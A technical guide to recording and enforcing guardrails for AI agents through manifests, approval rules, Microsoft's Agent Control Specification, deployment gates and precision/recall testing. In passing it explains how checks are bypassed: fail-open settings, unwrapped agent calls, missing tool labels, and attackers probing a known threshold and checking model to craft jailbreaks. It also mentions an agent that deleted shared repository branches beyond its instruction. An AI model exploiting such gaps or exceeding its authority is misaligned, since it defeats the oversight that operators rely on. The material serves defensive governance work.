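An approval rule needs an action, an approver, a time limit and an outcome for when nobody replies. AgentSpec has three possible outcomes: "reject", which is the default; "escalate", which notifies the next channel and extends the deadline; and "proceed", which approves the action automatically. The default wait is 300 seconds. If GymCoach used "proceed" and tried to delete a customer's training session while everyone was asleep, the deletion would go ahead after five minutes. A manifest that recorded only which action triggers the rule would still describe the deletion as needing human approval.

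The triggers also need checking. AgentSpec can require approval before a destructive tool runs, but it recognises destructive tools by a label that the developer adds. If the developer forgets the label, the tool can run without approval. AgentSpec can also require approval for high cost. It compares the estimated cost of a single turn with the company's spending-alert threshold, which for GymCoach is $150, against a monthly maximum of $200. GymCoach's replies are limited to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a turn should cost a few cents at most, and the approval rule in the file would almost certainly never fire.

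AgentSpec sends approval requests to a channel such as Slack or email but has no field for who may approve them. Mavračić's card for a bank's payments agent is stricter and treats any override without two people's approval as a critical failure. It also sets a target for staff to handle 95% of escalations on time, but Mavračić does not explain what happens to the payments in the other 5%.

### Exceptions

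An exception is an approved, time-limited departure from a required guardrail, so the manifest has to show who approved it, why, and how long it lasts, as a Policy Card does. In Mavračić's medical example, a remote clinic can override the normal rules for triage (sorting patients by urgency) for 12 hours if it records two people's approval and a reference for calling back. A period such as "12h" suits an override that staff invoke when they need it. A standing exception is better with an expiry date, because a reader can then tell whether it has lapsed without looking up when it began. The Policy Card format would accept a period of 99 years, so a company would want to set a maximum.

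A suppression in `agent.yaml` must contain a rule and a reason, but the approver and expiry date are optional. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, which covers workflow files, describes similar entries with a rule, a reason and an optional expiry date, but no field for an approver. Both formats therefore allow a permanent exception with no named approver.

AgentSpec's suppressions excuse an agent from an audit rule, not from a guardrail. They change the agent's audit score but not how it runs. AgentSpec logs suppressed rules but leaves them out of the score, so suppressing a failed rule raises the score. One of AgentSpec's examples suppresses the rule that destructive tools must have labels, because the company handles the matter "at the network layer". Since approvals depend on the same labels, this suppression would hide cases where someone forgot a label and the tool lost its approval requirement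 as a result.

An expiry date needs a consequence. When a suppression expires, the rule counts towards the score again. When an exception to a guardrail expires, the company should at least block the next deployment until somebody attaches the guardrail or renews the exception.

### Evidence and authorship

The evidence fields link each guardrail to its test results and to the logs of its decisions. Links are more practical than copies because test results change more often than the agent does. Nederveld compares an agent's file to a passport and keeps evaluation reports, audit schedules and escalation contacts in outside records, so that a change of staff doesn't require a new passport. Somebody can edit the report behind a link, but a digest of the report, stored next to the link, would reveal the edit.

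AgentSpec's evaluation section names test datasets and target scores, such as 0.85 for faithfulness (whether an answer is true to its source material). These are requirements, so a manifest also needs a link to the test results.

The manifest also needs an author, a date and a signature, and someone other than the author should also approve it. The company has to store the manifest's digest outside the file, because adding the digest to the file would change the digest. Mavračić's process records each card's version and digest in a registry before deployment, which also gives auditors an independent copy of the digest to compare.

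### AgentSpec and Policy Cards compared

Almost everything in `agent.yaml` is under the `spec` heading. A Policy Card has ten required sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, a mapping to standards and laws, and references. Each rule in the controls section allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person.

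| Fields | AgentSpec's `agent.yaml` | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name, version and description required; no owner, environment or risk tier | Owner, application, stakeholders and jurisdictions required; the version number is the card's own |
| Model and prompt | Model, fallback model and a reference to the prompt file; no prompt digest | References to other documents, such as model cards |
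| Tools and permissions | List of tools, with labels such as "destructive" | Rules about actions; no list of tools |
| Guardrails | Typed entries with an action and sometimes a threshold; no identifier, version, digest or failure behaviour | No guardrail entries; rules, and risk detectors with thresholds |
| Approvals | Triggers, time limit and outcome on timeout; no approver | Escalation as the effect of a rule |
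| Exceptions | To audit rules; approver and expiry optional | To action rules; approver, justification and validity period |
| Evidence | Test datasets, target scores and tracing settings | Log fields, retention periods and review intervals |
| Record | Optional author; no date or signature | Creation date; version and digest in a separate registry |

AgentSpec is a better starting point for a guardrail manifest than a Policy Card because it has guardrail entries that a company can extend with the missing fields. It would still need a second file for ownership and approval. A Policy Card describes what should happen but doesn't identify the software that enforces it. A company can't just add a guardrail section to the card, because Mavračić's validator, the program that checks cards for errors, rejects any property that the schema doesn't define. The company could instead keep the guardrails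 in a separate file and cite it in the card's references.

The validator's consistency checks are worth copying, whichever format a company uses. The validator confirms that a card doesn't expire before it takes effect and that logs are kept at least as long as the interval between reviews. It also confirms that the log fields include the evidence that rules and obligations depend on, since a rule could otherwise require evidence that nobody collects.

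These checks don't show that the rules cover every case. Mavračić gives three rules for the payments agent. The first allows low-risk payments of up to £2,000 to familiar payees, the second escalates risky payments and large ones to new payees, and the third denies payments when, for example, the customer's identity check has failed. A low-risk payment of £5,000 to a familiar payee matches none of them. A payment to an account flagged as a money mule can match both the first rule and the third. A manifest that uses rules like these therefore needs a default, preferably "deny", for actions that no rule covers, and an order of precedence for rules that conflict.

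### A manifest for InvestorRelationsAgent

Suppose that the private equity firm has repaired the gap in InvestorRelationsAgent's protection by attaching its check for personal data to the whole run. It has also given the agent a tool that emails capital call notices to investors. The manifest could look like this, with the digests shortened:

```yaml
agent:
  id: investor-relations-agent
  version: 2.1.0
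  environment: production
  owner: investor-relations-team
  purpose: answer questions about funds and send capital call notices
  risk_tier: high
  model: gpt-5.2
  fallback_model: none
  prompt_digest: sha256:3fa9...
  starts_runs: false
  tools:
    - name: send_notice
      limit: registered investors only, 20 per day
guardrails:
  - id: personal-data-in-answer
    version: pe-policies 0.2.0
    digest: sha256:c41d...
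    attached_to: run, final answer
    threshold: none
    check_model: none
    on_hit: block
    on_error: block
  - id: investor-confidentiality
    version: pe-policies 0.2.0
    digest: sha256:c41d...
    attached_to: run, final answer
    threshold: 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, lower is stricter
    check_model: gpt-4.1-mini
    on_hit: block
    on_error: block
  - id: question-checks
    see: PEConcierge manifest 12
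    digest: sha256:88e0...
approvals:
  - action: send_notice
    approver: investor relations manager on duty
    timeout: 4 hours
    on_timeout: reject
exceptions:
  - rule: check outgoing messages for personal data
    applies_to: send_notice
    reason: notices contain a bank account number, which the check blocks
    approved_by: head of compliance, employee 2207
    expires: 2027-01-31
evidence:
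  tests: results/ir-agent/2026-12-01, sha256:5d70...
  logs: guardrail-log/ir-agent
record:
  version: 7
  author: employee 3096
  date: 2026-12-03
  signature: ir-agent-7.sig
```

The `agent` block begins with the agent's identity (`id`, `version`, `environment`), the team responsible for it (`owner`) and its job (`purpose`). Its `risk_tier` is high because it handles investors' confidential information and can write to them. The `model` line uses the name from OpenAI's tutorial, though a dated name would be better if the provider offers one. The `fallback_model` line allows no substitute, so the agent stops if the provider has an outage. The `prompt_digest` would no longer match if someone edited the agent's instructions, for example by deleting the sentence about confidentiality.

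Much of the manifest depends on the line `starts_runs: false`, which is easy to overlook. The checks on users' questions belong to PEConcierge, the front-desk agent, so they would not run if a developer let follow-up questions go straight to InvestorRelationsAgent. The `limit` on `send_notice` is a permission that the email system has to enforce, because the model could request any address.

The first guardrail is the firm's existing check for personal data, now attached to the run's final answer. The `threshold` and `check_model` lines contain "none" because the firm's policy sets no threshold for this check, which uses a conventional detection program rather than a model. Writing "none" is better than leaving the lines out, since a reader could mistake a missing line for an oversight.

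The first guardrail does not look for people's names, so the second uses a model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check each answer for an investor's name next to an amount of money. The two guardrails share a `version` and a `digest` because they come from the same policy package. Both have `on_error: block`, which is the opposite of the default in OpenAI's library. Writing "block" in the manifest does not change how the software behaves, so the firm has to change the setting in the software and test it.

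The `question-checks` entry refers to PEConcierge's manifest instead of copying its four input checks. A copy would soon go out of date, and the digest pins the exact version the firm reviewed.

The `approvals` entry requires a manager to read each notice before the agent sends it. If nobody replies within four hours, the firm's application has to reject the notice, so an investor may receive it late. A late capital call is inconvenient, but defaulting to "proceed" would let the agent demand money from investors without anyone having read the notice.

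The `exceptions` entry exempts the `send_notice` tool from a company rule that every outgoing message must pass the check for personal data. The two guardrails on the final answer do not inspect the text of an email, so the firm would normally attach a check to the tool. But a capital call notice has to contain the account that investors should pay into, so the existing check would block every notice. The exception gives the firm until the end of January to write a check that accepts only its own account number. Until then, the manager's approval is the only protection against a notice with the wrong details.

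The `evidence` block gives the location and digest of the latest test results, and the location of the logs. The `record` block has a `version` separate from the agent's, because raising a threshold changes the manifest even if the agent stays the same. The signature is in a separate file, so signing the manifest doesn't alter it.

### What to leave out

A manifest should never contain passwords or API keys, because many people need to read it. AgentSpec's *The agent.yaml Manifest* describes a good alternative, which is to name a secret without including it, as in `$secret:prod-groq-key`. AgentSpec's audit also requires API keys to use `$secret` instead of `$env`, which reads them from an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits when it starts). But by default `$secret` reads from an environment variable too, so an agent can apparently satisfy the rule without a secret manager.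 A manifest could also name the store that holds the key.

Full prompts should also stay out of the manifest. They often describe internal procedures, and an attacker who has read an agent's instructions can write messages that exploit their wording. A digest of the prompt is enough to detect a change. Nobody can recover the prompt from the digest, so the company has to keep the full text in a restricted store for reviewers.

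Detection rules need the most protection. The policy file in OpenAI's tutorial lists the thresholds, the name of the checking model, and the full instructions for the topic filter. The checking model is GPT-4.1 mini, which anyone with an OpenAI account can use. An attacker who had all three could test messages privately until one scored below the 0.7 threshold, and send only that one to the firm. The manifest can include the threshold and the model's name for auditors if it records only a digest of the instructions.

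A digest of a very short text offers little protection, because an outsider can compute the digests of likely words and compare them. A company that wants to hide its list of blocked topics should therefore compute one digest for the whole file rather than one per topic. For outside readers, it can publish a shorter manifest that omits thresholds and the names of checking models. Mavračić suggests encrypting a card so that only authorised agents and overseers can read it, but the company would then have to manage keys for all of them.

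## How manifests are produced and enforced

An employee could write the manifest for InvestorRelationsAgent from what the team knows about the agent. A program could instead generate it by querying the platform that runs the agent. The firm could also write the manifest first and have the software around the agent execute it, so that editing the file changes the checks.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it becomes false |
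|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | What the team knows and intends | A document for people to read | Somebody changes the agent but not the document |
| Generated from the platform | The platform's current settings | A dated copy of those settings | The settings change after the query, or a check sits in code that the platform can't inspect |
| Written first and executed | Rules, and the points at which they apply | A file that the running system loads and obeys | The agent's software takes a route on which it never consults the file |

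### Handwritten and generated manifests

Some fields, such as the reason for an exception, have to come from a person. But a handwritten manifest has no connection to the software, so it stays accurate only while people update and follow it. Heil (2026), in *Your AI Agents Aren't Governed. They're Just Polite*, recalls writing a clean PDF of governance rules, with clear roles, that nobody followed.

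Putting the rules in the agent's prompt is not much better. The README for Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a set of open-source tools that check agents' actions, reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% in red-team tests (staged attacks) for safety rules in prompts and 0.00% for the toolkit. However, software that blocks every forbidden call should score zero by design, and the figure probably leaves out harmful calls that no rule forbids.

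Nobody has to remember to update a generated manifest. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes how administrators configure Foundry's guardrails in a web portal. A program could read those settings every night and write them to a file, but it would record accidental changes along with deliberate ones. If an administrator removed the jailbreak filter by accident, the next manifest would correctly omit it and show no sign of a mistake. Somebody would have to compare it with the previous version to notice.

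Generated manifests also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Microsoft described controls that would let a company tighten an agent's access during a task, for example by blocking changes to data while still allowing the agent to read it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*. A manifest generated before such a change would overstate what the agent could do afterward.

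### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on June 2, 2026, as part of the toolkit. ACS consists of an open format for manifests and software to run it. The manifests determine where in an agent's work the checks run and which rules they apply. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes that the security company Zenity had launched a separate Agent Control Standard, also called ACS, six days earlier.

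Every agent framework has its own places for attaching checks, so a company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times. General-purpose policy engines can decide whether a login may use a resource, but they don't account for an agent's history. In Microsoft's example, they would let an agent post to the messaging service Slack even after it had read a confidential document.

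The program that runs the agent, called the host, stops at certain moments and sends ACS a description of the situation. ACS applies a rule and returns a verdict. ACS can't block anything by itself, so the host carries out the verdict.

#### The manifest and its eight interception points

The manifest's main blocks are `policies`, which lists the rules and their locations, and `intervention_points`, which assigns a rule to a moment in the agent's work. ("Intervention point" is Microsoft's term for an interception point.) A `tools` block describes the agent's tools, `annotators` lists outside sources of evidence, and `approval` sets where requests for human approval go.

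A manifest can also inherit from parent files through a block called `extends`, which makes it easy to give every agent a company's basic rules. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the README for the engine, the toolkit merges these files before the engine evaluates them. A company should archive the merged version, because an edit to a parent file can change an agent's rules without changing the agent's own file.

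The private equity firm could use the eight points like this:

| Interception point | When the host consults ACS | Possible use for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Refuse to start with an outdated policy |
| `input` | When a request arrives | Reject jailbreaks |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives the conversation | Remove investors' phone numbers |
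| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the host acts | Stop a response that reveals the agent's instructions |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Check who will receive a capital call notice |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns a result | Mask bank details in an investor's record |
| `output` | Before the final answer leaves | Block an answer that names an investor |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Record a summary for auditors |

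Checks at `post_tool_call` or `output` could have caught the phone number that reached the firm's manager after a handoff, provided the firm's host consulted ACS at those points for every agent.

#### From a snapshot to a verdict

At each point, the host sends a snapshot, a structured description that can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and any approvals. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so a rule can depend on earlier events only if the host includes them in the snapshot.

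ACS turns the snapshot into a standard policy input. This input contains the name of the interception point, the value to check (such as a tool's arguments), the full snapshot, the evidence, and the description of any tool involved. The evidence comes from annotators, which can be classifiers, language models acting as judges, or outside services such as a scanner for confidential data. The rule, not the annotator, determines the outcome. For example, an annotator might score an email as 90% likely to contain confidential data, and the rule determines whether 90% is too high.

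Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same verdict. That holds only if the annotators also return the same results. A language model may give the same email different scores, so a rule that relies on its score could allow the email once and deny it later.

The announcement has four verdicts. With `allow`, the action goes ahead. With `warn`, it goes ahead and the host records or displays a warning. With `deny`, the host must block it. With `escalate`, the host asks for approval, and blocks the action if nobody has configured an approver.

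In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, an approver can allow an escalated action, deny it or suspend it for later. The approver never receives an action that a rule has denied, so if a manager should be able to overrule a check, its rule has to escalate the action instead of denying it. Escalation at `post_tool_call` can't stop the tool, which has already run. If the tool has sent an email, for example, the approver can decide only whether the agent gets the confirmation.

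ACS fails closed. If a rule or an annotator breaks, the verdict is `deny`, with a reason that begins `runtime_error`, so an engineer can tell a fault from a real refusal. But a company can connect the toolkit in a way that appears to fail open. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which documents an integration for AWS's agent library, lists "proceed" as one of three settings for errors. OpenAI's guardrails library fails open by default.

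#### The email agent

Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that may not write to anyone outside the company. Its manifest assigns one rule, `email_policy`, to `pre_tool_call`, and lists one tool, `send_email`, with the clearance "internal". The rule is in Rego, a language for writing policies, and sits in a separate folder. A forbidden email gets this treatment:

1. The model requests `send_email` with an outside address in the `to` field.
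2. Before running the tool, the host sends ACS a snapshot containing the tool's name and arguments.
3. ACS looks up `pre_tool_call` in the manifest, extracts the arguments and adds the description of `send_email`.
4. ACS runs the Rego rule, which finds an outside recipient and returns `deny`.
5. The host blocks the call, and no email leaves the company.

Microsoft evaluates the same manifest from Python and from JavaScript (in Node) and gets `deny` both times. Each program gives ACS a made-up tool call, so neither has to call a language model. A company can therefore test its rules quickly and cheaply after every edit. In August 2026, Microsoft promoted a similar approach for agents on Foundry as a way to prove controls "without model variance".

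As a record, though, the email agent's manifest leaves out useful information. It gives the folder that holds the rule but no digest, so somebody could rewrite the rule to accept outside recipients without changing the manifest. The clearance "internal" is a label that has an effect only if a rule reads it. The manifest also lacks an owner and an approver. A company could add both under `metadata`, which accepts any content.

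The rule's wording also matters. If `send_email` also accepted a cc field, a rule that checked only `to` would let the agent copy anyone on the email.

#### The version in June 2026

The specification was at version 0.3.1-beta in June 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the toolkit's documentation page, describes it as a public preview whose manifest details may change before general release.

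Some details had already changed. In the announcement, a rule redacts text by attaching an "effect" to one of the four verdicts. The engine's README, also from June, has no effects and includes a fifth verdict, `transform`, which gives the host a modified value to use instead. Both documents give the version as 0.3.1-beta. A launch-day post, Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), lists five checkpoints instead of eight. The toolkit is versioned separately and reached 4.1.0 on June 9, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. A manifest for an agent that uses ACS should therefore record both the specification version and the exact engine package, preferably with a digest of the package.

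#### How an executed manifest becomes false

An executed manifest is accurate only for the code paths where the host calls ACS. Microsoft's Python software includes wrappers for common frameworks, which block whatever they can't check. The wrapper for OpenAI's Agents SDK checks agents that a program starts with `run` and blocks `run_sync` and `run_streamed`. But a developer can still call the unwrapped object elsewhere in the program, and ACS won't check that call.

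An incomplete snapshot has a similar effect. A rule against sending email after reading a confidential document works only if the host labels the document as confidential. Without the label, the rule detects no violation and the manifest still looks correct. The host also chooses whether ACS runs in "enforce" mode, in which a denial stops the action, and the manifest has no block to record that choice.

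A control can also be listed without being implemented. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists execution rings, which are privilege levels for agents, among the toolkit's features. The release notes for version 3.6.0, from May 2026, describe the rings as "previously stubs" and as now enforcing real isolation. Before that release, a manifest could have accurately recorded an agent's ring even though the ring did not isolate the agent.

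### One policy package for every team

OpenAI's private equity tutorial takes a simpler approach to central control. The firm in the example keeps one guardrail configuration in a GitHub repository and turns it into a Python package, which every team installs with a single command. OpenAI presents this as a solution when promising pilots stall because nobody can say whether they are safe to deploy. The security team can review one policy instead of asking each team about its own.

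Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a proposal from May, explains that companies using the toolkit copy their policies into folders, build them into software images or rewrite them for each deployment. These companies want to publish one set of basic rules for all their agents, and to roll out a new version gradually or return to an old one.

A repository contains every version the firm has published, but it doesn't show which version each running agent has loaded. Python's installer, pip, often leaves an existing package in place. In the tutorial, it prints "Requirement already satisfied" for the guardrails library and keeps version 0.2.1. A team that reran the install command for the policy package could likewise keep an old copy. Even after an upgrade, an agent that reads its policy only at startup will keep using the old policy until somebody restarts it. The firm could solve this by having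 each agent log the package version and the policy file's digest at startup.

The repository also doesn't show which agents bypass the guarded client, as the tutorial's own agents do. A firm could find such agents by comparing OpenAI's usage records with the guarded client's logs. If an API key appears in the usage records but has no entries in the logs, some program is probably using the ordinary client. A gateway that holds the key, applies the policy and forwards the calls is more reliable, because teams never have the key.

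A gateway can't detect an agent that runs on an employee's personal account with another provider. To find such agents, a company has to search its machines. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft is expanding its discovery tools to recognise 60 types of local agents.

### Deriving guardrails from design documents

Many of a company's rules are written in design documents, where no software can enforce them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that finds those rules and turns them into guardrails.

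A language model reads an agent's requirements, technical designs and code, and extracts the sentences that set security rules. It sorts them into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs, and a second AI agent checks its work. The system then adds examples from the documents and produces a "policy tree" that links each rule to its source. For example, the documents for a human resources agent included an instruction to flag any article containing employee identifiers, and the system turned this into a rule about unacceptable outputs.

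The system next converts the tree into prompts for two checking models, one for inputs and one for outputs. A security engineer reviews the prompts before deployment. Each model classifies a message and gives a reason, and the surrounding software allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

With the links in a manifest, an auditor could trace a guardrail to the decision behind it, and a team that changed a design document could see which guardrails to review. However, an engineer can edit a prompt directly during review without changing the tree, and the deployed guardrail may then no longer match the rule that the link supports. The manifest should therefore also contain a digest of the final prompt.

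The system missed many rules when tested against reference policies that security engineers wrote for the human resources agent and for an agent in a security operations centre. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for the first agent and 19.4% for the second, and no other model found more than 18% for either. Current models would probably do much better, since all of these date from 2025 or earlier. But reviewers still need to read the original documents as well as the tree, because a missed rule has no entry in the tree and is hard to notice.

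The finished guardrails also made many errors, classifying between 68% and 73% of test messages correctly with GPT-4o as the checking model. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that the guardrails are useful as a first line of defence, with people handling ambiguous cases. That may be true for an internal assistant, but misclassifying more than a quarter of messages would be too unreliable for an agent that emails investors.

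### A deployment gate

A deployment gate is an automatic step in the release process that blocks any agent without a valid manifest. According to Microsoft's release notes, version 3.6.0 of the toolkit added a gate for GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code. The toolkit's `agt verify` command can also stop a release if the evidence from the running agent is weak.

At the private equity firm, a gate could make four checks before releasing InvestorRelationsAgent:

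- The manifest has every required field and a valid signature, and somebody other than its author has approved it.
- The digests in the manifest match the current prompt, policy package and test results, as well as PEConcierge's manifest. If a colleague has changed PEConcierge's input checks, the release stops until somebody reviews the effect on InvestorRelationsAgent.
- The agent has every guardrail that its risk tier requires, or a current exception. The exception for `send_notice` would stop counting after January 31, 2027.
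- The guardrails work in a trial run. The gate has the agent return a dummy phone number after a handoff and confirms that the answer doesn't get out. It then disconnects the model that checks for investors' names and confirms that the agent's answers stop.

The trial run takes the longest, but it is the only one of these checks that tests the agent itself.

A gate covers only the releases that go through it. After a release, an administrator can still change a guardrail in Foundry's portal, and a developer can start an agent on a laptop without releasing anything. The firm can narrow these gaps by making the gate the only source of something the agent needs, such as a login to the investor database that expires after a week. It could also use `agent_startup` in ACS as a second gate. The host would put the digest of the loaded policy in the snapshot, and a rule would deny startup if that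 digest wasn't on the approved list.

### Central rules and the teams that avoid them

Central rules can backfire. A team that has to wait three weeks for a signature may run its agent from a personal account instead, leaving the agent without the company's guardrails or a manifest. This may have happened at the CrowdStrike customer that found far more agents than it had approved.

OpenAI argues that clear, automated guardrails speed teams up and that pilots can reach production "in weeks, not quarters", but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for automatic checks, because installing a package takes a minute and the long delays usually come from waiting for people.

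A company can therefore reserve human review for the agents that could do serious damage. The private equity firm might grade its requirements like this:

| Risk tier | Example | Manifest | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Answers questions from public documents | Generated automatically | Automatic checks |
| Medium | Reads internal deal records | Generated, with an owner and purpose added | Automatic checks and a colleague's review |
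| High | Sends capital call notices | Written first and executed | Automatic checks, a trial run and the security team's approval |

Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the README for Microsoft's toolkit, describes every layer as optional and recommends adding more as the risk grows. But in the launch announcement, Microsoft warned that "Optional security tends to go unadopted" when explaining why it built checks into the route that every action takes. A company can follow both pieces of advice by making the lowest tier compulsory and automatic, so that avoiding it saves a team almost no time.

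The grading is easy to abuse. Microsoft offers developers without security expertise a questionnaire in Foundry that recommends guardrails based on an agent's audience, data access and purpose. It is a helpful starting point, but the team filling in such a form usually wants to release its agent soon and has a reason to describe it as harmless. The gate should set the minimum tier based on the agent's tools and data access, so that adding a tool like `send_notice` makes an agent high-risk whatever the team wrote on the form.

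## Recording how well each guardrail works

A deployment gate can confirm that a guardrail catches one dummy phone number, but that doesn't show how many real ones it would miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on agents' actions, such as deleting a database. Two of the checks searched the text of each action for suspicious patterns. One, with 174 rules, missed 13% of the actions it should have blocked, and the other, with 50 patterns, missed 86%. A manifest that records only "attached" would have the same entry for both.

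Each guardrail's entry should link to test results that give the test set and its digest, the date, the exact configuration tested, the precision and recall, and any known gaps. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows a good way to identify a test set. Its configuration file lists a public dataset of jailbreak attempts, the portion to use and the labels that count as attacks. The manifest only needs to add the digest to these details.

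The model that runs a check may not be the one named in its settings, so the test record should name the model that answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the checks, but the provider served Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name field in each response. Such a switch can greatly change how many harmful actions a check misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, a difference that Yang attributes mostly to the version.

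### Precision and recall

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Anthropic built it to stop overeager actions, such as an earlier case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of 253 actions:

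| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Action exceeded the agent's authority | 27 (true positives) | 115 (false negatives) |
| Action was authorised | 22 (false positives) | 89 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of blocked actions that should have been blocked, here 27 / (27 + 22), or 55%. Recall is the share of actions requiring a block that the guardrail blocked, here 27 / (27 + 115), or 19%. A manifest needs to record both because a guardrail can achieve high precision by flagging only a few cases, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, and perfect recall by blocking everything.

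Auto mode did much better in Anthropic's own tests, where it missed 17% of overeager actions (83% recall), according to gu-log (2026). The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic used 52 real incidents, while the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate on such incidents could be roughly 9% to 30%. A manifest that recorded "recall 83%" without naming the test set would mislead a company whose agents often work near the limits of their permissions.

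Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls. If 100 of every 100,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would catch 83 of them and wrongly block about 400 harmless calls, a precision of 17%. On a test set that was half dangerous calls, the same error rates would give a precision above 99%. The manifest should include all four counts so that readers can work out the precision for their own traffic.

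### What eight successes out of eight can support

In its private equity tutorial, OpenAI tests the firm's policy on 21 labelled samples, 8 of which are jailbreak attempts. Every guardrail scores 100% for precision and recall, but the test is short enough that a mediocre filter can get a perfect score by luck.

If a filter's true catch rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of catching all n attacks is pⁿ. A filter that catches 80% of jailbreaks would catch eight out of eight about 17% of the time, so the firm can't rule out that it has such a filter. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives

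p = 0.05^(1/n)

which is the lowest catch rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence. For n = 8, it is 69%.

| Test in the tutorial | Result | Lowest catch rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Personal data | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Jailbreaks | 8 of 8 | 69% |
| Off-topic questions | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| Red-team run on the whole agent | 33 of 33 | 91% |

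The formula works for false alarms too. The jailbreak filter correctly let the other 13 samples through, but a filter that wrongly blocked one message in five could have done the same. To support a catch rate of 99%, the firm would need to see the filter catch 299 attacks in a row. Even then, the bound would apply only to attacks like those in the test set, and real attackers look for attacks that the filter misses.

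The red-team run uses Promptfoo, an open-source tool in which one model writes attacks, the agent responds, and another model call judges whether the attack succeeded. The agent withstood all 33 attacks. OpenAI's report divides the attacks into four categories. If the categories are about equal in size, each has about eight attacks, and the bound for each category is again about 69%. OpenAI recommends at least 50 attacks per type for a production system.

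This result belongs in the agent's entry, not the jailbreak filter's, because any of the agent's guardrails could have stopped an attack. The red-team script also appears to include a topic check from earlier in the tutorial that the finished agent lacks. If so, the firm tested a slightly better-protected agent than the one it deployed.

An evidence entry for the jailbreak filter could look like this, with an invented date, model version and digests:

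```yaml
test_evidence:
  guardrail: Jailbreak
  test_set: guardrail_test_data.jsonl, sha256:e18c...
  date: 2026-12-01
  configuration: pe-policies 0.1.0, sha256:90af...
  threshold: 0.7
  check_model_served: gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14
  jailbreaks: 8 caught, 0 missed
  other_samples: 0 blocked, 13 let through
  precision: 100%
  recall: 100% (at least 69% at 95% confidence)
  known_gaps: text from tools; attacks spread over several messages
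```

### A threshold tuned without labels

OpenAI's tutorial also includes a program that adjusts thresholds automatically. It tests the guardrails, lowers a threshold by 0.05 if recall is below 90%, and tests again, for up to five rounds. To demonstrate it, OpenAI deliberately sets the jailbreak and topic filters' thresholds too lax, at 0.95.

The jailbreak filter catches six of eight attempts at a threshold of 0.95 and all eight at 0.90, so the program stops adjusting it there. The topic filter scores zero for both precision and recall in every round. The program keeps lowering that filter's threshold until the rounds run out at 0.70, and still saves the result as a tuned configuration.

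The topic filter was working. The program's log shows it flagging seven or eight of the 16 samples in each round. But the samples have labels only for jailbreaks, so the program had no correct answers for checking the topic filter. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* warns developers to include labels for every guardrail they test. The program probably treated each missing label as "should not trigger". Every flag would then count as a false alarm, making precision zero. With no samples labeled off-topic, recall would be zero divided by zero, which the program apparently reports as zero.

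The topic filter ended up at 0.70 only because that is five steps of 0.05 down from 0.95. This did no harm, since 0.70 is also the firm's existing setting. Fifteen steps would have put the filter at 0.20, where it might reject many legitimate questions.

The change to the jailbreak filter is more worrying. The tuned configuration raises the firm's threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 because the program stopped at the first value that met the target. Installing this file would make the filter less strict, but a manifest that recorded only "threshold tuned" would make the change look like an improvement.

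For a change like this, the manifest should record the thresholds in force before and after, the four counts at each, the digest of the tuning samples, why the program stopped, and who approved the result. It should show the topic filter's scores as "not measured" instead of zero. The firm should also test the new thresholds on fresh samples, since the perfect jailbreak score comes from the same 16 samples the program used to choose the threshold. A deployment gate could reject any tuned configuration in which a guardrail missed its target or had no labelled attacks.

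### Tests on agents' actions

A guardrail may do well on users' messages but badly on an agent's actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guardrail models detected unsafe tool calls when the user had asked for something malicious, but did much worse when a prompt injection caused the calls. Several also flagged harmless calls just because an injection appeared earlier in the conversation. The manifest should therefore give separate results for malicious users and for injected instructions.

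Some harm is visible only across a whole run. ATBench, a benchmark that *UniGuard* (2026) uses, shows the guardrail the available tools, the calls, their results and the agent's final behaviour. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which covers 580 scenarios, a guardrail corrected 19.9% of agents' failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Many of these failures were ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a necessary call. A guardrail like this is worth having because it rarely interferes when nothing is wrong, but it leaves about four in five failures uncorrected.

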